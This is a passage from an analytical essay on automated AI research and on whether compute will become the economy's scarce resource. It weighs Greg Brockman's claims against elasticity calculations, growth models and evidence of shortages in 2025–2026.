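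AI also shows signs of progress in choosing experiments. Anthropic tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions by asking it to pick the next step, which is a smaller decision than picking the project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

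In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true" automated AI researcher by March 2028, adding that the company might fail completely. The announcement included no test for either goal. OpenAI had probably met the first if an intern only has to carry out research tasks that someone else has specified, as in the overnight optimization and the chip work. METR's findings, although they concern a different company, suggest that it had not if an intern must be able to take a project through to a significant result alone.

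Brockman spoke more boldly in 2026 than in 2025. The show notes to his April interview with Kantrowitz list AI self-improvement as a topic and say he believed AI was entering a "new takeoff phase", with AGI 70–80% achieved. When OpenAI launched its Astra model later that year, he told Thompson that "we're into the AGI era now". He thought Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold for AGI. That claim is about the models' capability, and a model could meet many definitions of AGI while people still decided what the laboratory should study.

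How soon the loop might close is still unclear. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But early gains are a poor guide to where the limit lies. In the production function, the first doubling of labor raises output 1.5 times with perfect substitutes and 1.33 times when r = −1, a difference well within METR's margin of error. Even if labor can replace compute, new ideas may become harder to find faster than research effort can grow to compensate. Erdil and colleagues (2024), whom Whitfill and Wu cite on this point, found it possible that research effort would grow fast enough, but the evidence was imperfect and mixed.

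## Compute as the economy's scarce resource

Whitfill and Wu asked whether anything in a laboratory can substitute for compute. Brockman makes a larger claim, that compute is what people will want more of in an economy with AGI, and how far it holds depends on the same question. An economy can be "short of compute" in three senses, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

### Scarce, a bottleneck, or binding

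A resource is scarce if people would take more of it than exists when it is free, so it has a price. Socks are scarce in this sense. A resource is a bottleneck for a firm if more of it would increase the firm's output, but more of the firm's other inputs would not. A resource is a binding constraint on the economy if more of it would raise total output.

In practice, many inputs each limit an economy's output a little. By a standard result in economics, 1% more of an input in a competitive market raises output by roughly 1% times that input's share of total income. If compute accounted for 2% of national income, 10% more compute would raise output by about 0.2%.

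Suppose a company has 10,000 chips in a warehouse because the utility cannot connect its data center for another year. The chips are scarce, and another firm would buy them, but more chips would not help this company because it lacks electricity. Now suppose it gets the power and runs 1,000 agents, but its staff have time to check the work of only 50. Compute still has a price, but more of it would only add to the work waiting to be checked, as happened with code review.

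A firm can also be short of compute when the economy is not. If OpenAI outbids Anthropic for a data center, OpenAI's shortage eases, Anthropic's gets worse, and total output may hardly change.

### The argument and its missing step

Brockman's argument in August 2025 was roughly that people can always benefit from more compute and buy more of it as the price falls. He expected machines to make material goods for almost nothing, so people would stop competing over them. How a society distributes compute would then become one of its most important questions.

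This argument needs one more premise, that supply cannot catch up with demand. Otherwise compute would become cheap along with everything else. Brockman stated the premise in June 2026, when he said there would not be "enough compute in the world to satisfy all the demand", according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. By then he was also talking to Thompson about a "compute-powered economy", which is closer to "compute-bound economy" than anything he said in 2025. He has a stake in the argument. At the Sequoia Capital event, he said, "We buy, rent, build compute, and we resell it at a margin."

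### Does more compute always pay?

Brockman told Latent Space that there will "always be more return on more compute". Someone with plenty of food and housing could still want a film with finer detail, or an AI that spent the equivalent of 100 years thinking about what would be best for that one person.

Brockman's evidence was that the OpenAI researchers with the most compute run the biggest projects. This shows that compute is scarce inside OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about the returns to compute, because OpenAI presumably gives the most compute to the projects it expects most from, and a bigger project is not always more valuable.

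The launches are better evidence that compute is scarce. OpenAI moved compute from research to serving users when it released ChatGPT in 2022 and again when it released a new image generator in 2025. By swyx's figures, ChatGPT gained a million users in five days and the image generator 100 million. OpenAI could not get more capacity in time, so it gave up some research for each launch. Brockman told AI Engineer that the company tries hard to avoid such transfers because they amount to "mortgaging the future". Compute was a bottleneck in the strict sense for this one firm, but two sudden surges in demand do not establish a lasting shortage.

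Returns on compute can stay positive but shrink until they are not worth the money. Brockman usually answers this concern with scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably with more data and compute. In 2026 he told Kantrowitz that there was "still no wall in sight" and that apparent walls had turned out to be bugs. But scaling laws describe how well models perform, not what that performance is worth, and the improvements can be predictable even as they get smaller.

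Brockman's better reply, which he credits to OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, is that a token (a small chunk of text) from a strong model is worth far more than one from a weak model. The value of compute could therefore keep rising even if each doubling of compute improved the models less than the one before.

### A fifth of the price, five times the use

Brockman cited o3 to support his claim that demand grows as prices fall. OpenAI cut the model's price by 80%, and he said he thought revenue had stayed level or risen. Level revenue at a fifth of the price means five times the use, which is an elasticity of demand of 1 (log 5 / log 5). If revenue had instead risen by 20%, use would have grown sixfold, for an elasticity of about 1.1 (log 6 / log 5).

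An elasticity of 1 would result if every doubling of use were worth the same amount to a customer. Such a customer always gets more return from more compute, as Brockman says, but spends the same total whatever the price.

If the price fell because each answer took a fifth of the computing, five times as many answers would also need the same hardware as before. If the elasticity were 1.5, demand for answers would grow enough to require 2.2 times as much hardware, by the same formula as for programmers' labor.

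The effect of the price cut is uncertain because AI use was already growing quickly, and some of the new demand for o3 probably came from people switching from OpenAI's other models.

Brockman also said that OpenAI was so short of compute that further large price cuts would not increase use. When supply is fixed, a lower price increases demand but not the amount of compute available. OpenAI was already rationing use by means other than price, such as switching people to a different model once they had used up their GPT-5 allowance.

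Rationing may also explain a bolder estimate. According to Goldman's *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (2025), Brockman thought that ten times the compute would bring OpenAI close to ten times the revenue. If the price elasticity of demand were 1, selling ten times as much would not raise revenue, because the price would have to fall tenfold. At an elasticity of 2, revenue would rise 3.2 times. A ninefold rise would require an elasticity of about 22, unless many customers were already waiting to buy at the current price or demand kept growing while OpenAI added capacity.

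Goldman put OpenAI's commitments in November 2025 at roughly $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts of capacity, compared with reported revenue of about $13 billion a year. Chip orders are a poor guide to what final customers will pay, because the sellers were helping to finance the buyers. Nvidia was taking a stake in OpenAI, which bought its chips, and had reportedly discussed guaranteeing loans for OpenAI's data centers.

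### Can supply catch up?

AI prices have fallen so fast that a permanent shortage sounds implausible. In 2025 Brockman estimated that they were falling about tenfold a year, probably more. Swyx had a chart showing that the price of the same level of intelligence had fallen 1,000-fold in the roughly two and a half years since GPT-4's release. In 2026 Brockman told the Big Technology Podcast that some yearly price cuts had reached a factor of 100.

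Brockman answers that use will grow even faster. In June 2026 he guessed that 10 to 20 million people used agents, while ChatGPT had about a billion users. Giving agents to all of them would multiply the number of agent users by 50 to 100. If the computing needed per task fell tenfold a year, two years of gains would offset that growth without any new chips. A lasting shortage therefore requires each person to use far more as well, and Brockman called the current depth of use "tiny compared to where we're going". Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, said at the same event that demand for AI was already growing faster than efficiency.

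The two trends can coexist if last year's models become cheap while the newest stay expensive. Brockman expects this. He told Big Technology that frontier models would always be the most expensive tier.

OpenAI itself has remained short of compute. When ChatGPT launched, Brockman's team asked him how much compute to buy, and he answered "All of it". He told the Sequoia audience that OpenAI had not caught up with demand since. According to a transcript on Versolexis, he said in April 2026 that the company lacked the compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems.

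Electricity, rather than chips, may be limiting the supply of computing power. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), recorded that October, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman why the industry didn't just make more GPUs, the chips that run AI. "Because we need to make more electrons", Altman replied. He expected natural gas to help in the short term and fusion and solar power to dominate later.

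Brockman had already conceded on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by the Stripe co-founder John Collison, that it was "very possible that we end up bottlenecked on energy". He trusted markets to provide the power once the need was clear. Collison objected that exponential growth is much harder in permitting, real estate and power plants than in software.

Brockman's optimism about the power supply weakens his conclusion that compute will stay scarce. If markets supply all the power that data centers need, one of the main reasons for that scarcity disappears. If they do not, electricity is the real limit, and the owners of power plants will collect much of the gain. One can count energy as part of compute, as this account does, but then knowing that compute is scarce does not help anyone decide whether to build a chip factory or a power station.

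Cowen also wondered whether superintelligence might need little compute. Altman said he would bet "every day" that people would find new uses for any compute this freed up. He was more worried that a change in hardware, such as a full move to computing with light, would strand much of the investment.

### What cheap goods would leave scarce

If machines could make any material good almost for free, they could make chips, power lines and data centers that way too. Brockman's argument therefore depends on either a demand for compute that never levels off, unlike the demand for chairs, or a physical obstacle that affects compute in particular. He acknowledged physical obstacles in general, saying that almost any science-fiction dream might be possible by 2045 except where the speed of moving atoms set the limit.

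AI cannot manufacture land. Altman said on the podcast Conversations with Tyler that he would be very disappointed if food were not cheaper within a decade, and he bet that healthcare would get cheaper too. But housing looked "super hard" to him. People could then end up spending on rent what they saved on goods, and those with plenty of compute might still compete mainly over where to live.

Physical processes also take time. OpenAI once trained a robot hand to unscramble a Rubik's Cube, and the hand could run for about 20 hours before a tendon broke and a mechanical engineer had to repair it. More compute would not have prevented these breakages. The team eventually moved to software, where its work became GitHub Copilot. Brockman agreed with swyx that waiting for the real world was "a pretty fundamental barrier", but said that an AI can run many copies at once and think hard before each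 action. Compute would then make each experiment more informative, though not faster.

Human attention is another limit. Sequoia Capital published Brockman's April 2026 talk under the title *Why Human Attention Is the New Bottleneck*, and he told Thompson that programmers were becoming managers who supply vision, judgment and feedback. Someone who needs ten minutes to judge a result can judge 48 in an eight-hour day. At that rate, if 100,000 agents each finished one task a day, checking all the results would take more than 2,000 people. AI reviewers could do some of the checking, which would require more compute, but only as far as people trust them, and Brockman told Kantrowitz that trust in agents has to be earned.

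### Two kinds of growth model

Economists who model growth with advanced AI disagree about whether compute would be the scarce resource, and their answers depend on whether it can replace these other inputs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones consider an economy that needs many kinds of work together. Automated work becomes cheap, so spending shifts towards what is hard to automate, and that sets the pace of growth. Abundant compute would be a small part of such an economy.

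Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) instead assumes that compute can do all economically valuable work. As compute expands, it takes over all the work that growth depends on, output grows with it, and labor's share of income falls towards zero. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of compute, an extreme version of what Brockman worried about.

The production function from the discussion of AI research shows where the two part ways. Let K now be the economy's compute and L everything else, including land, attention and time. Both start at 1 and earn half of all income, a split chosen only for illustration. Compute then grows tenfold:

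| Elasticity of substitution | Output (1 = before) | Compute's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 76% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 9% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, compute is a serious constraint at first but soon stops being one, and a further 10% of it would then add less than 1% to output. With an elasticity of 2, compute matters more as its supply grows. Brockman's picture fits the second case and depends on AI being able to replace most of what is now in L.

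Even so, society might not have to distribute compute itself. Where anyone can buy it at the market price, giving people money lets them buy compute. When companies or governments ration compute, its distribution becomes a separate question from the distribution of money.

### Shortages in 2026

Governments already ration compute. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so compute may well be a bottleneck for a Chinese laboratory that cannot get the chips it wants. However, this shortage is caused by a law, and others can still use the chips.

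American firms were also short of compute, though no law restricted their supply. At the Sequoia Capital event in April 2026, Brockman's interviewer quoted Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, as saying that the availability of GPUs that year "rounds to zero". Brockman replied that OpenAI was constantly looking for more. Garman's company rents out chips, so he benefits from talk of a shortage, but his remark suggests that the shortage extended well beyond OpenAI.

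Investment shows that companies expect the demand to last, but not that it will. OpenAI raised $122 billion in the first half of 2026, much of it for infrastructure, according to Big Technology. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI for customers and chips, called OpenAI's spending "YOLOing", slang for gambling recklessly.

The furthest-reaching effect outside the industry was on electricity. Goldman reported in November 2025 that demand from data centers was already driving up energy prices and causing a political backlash in nearby communities. Higher prices mean that AI firms are competing with everyone else for power, but they do not show that the economy would produce more if it had more chips.

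None of this shows that compute was holding back the economy as a whole. If it were, output should rise sharply wherever businesses got more compute. In software, Demirer and colleagues found far more code but only about 30% more releases, which suggests that human effort was the tighter limit there.

The income-share measure is also hard to meet. For 10% more compute to add 2% to output, about a fifth of all income would have to go to compute. The share could be smaller if rationing kept the price of compute below what customers would pay, as Brockman's account of OpenAI suggests, but that gap would have to be very large.
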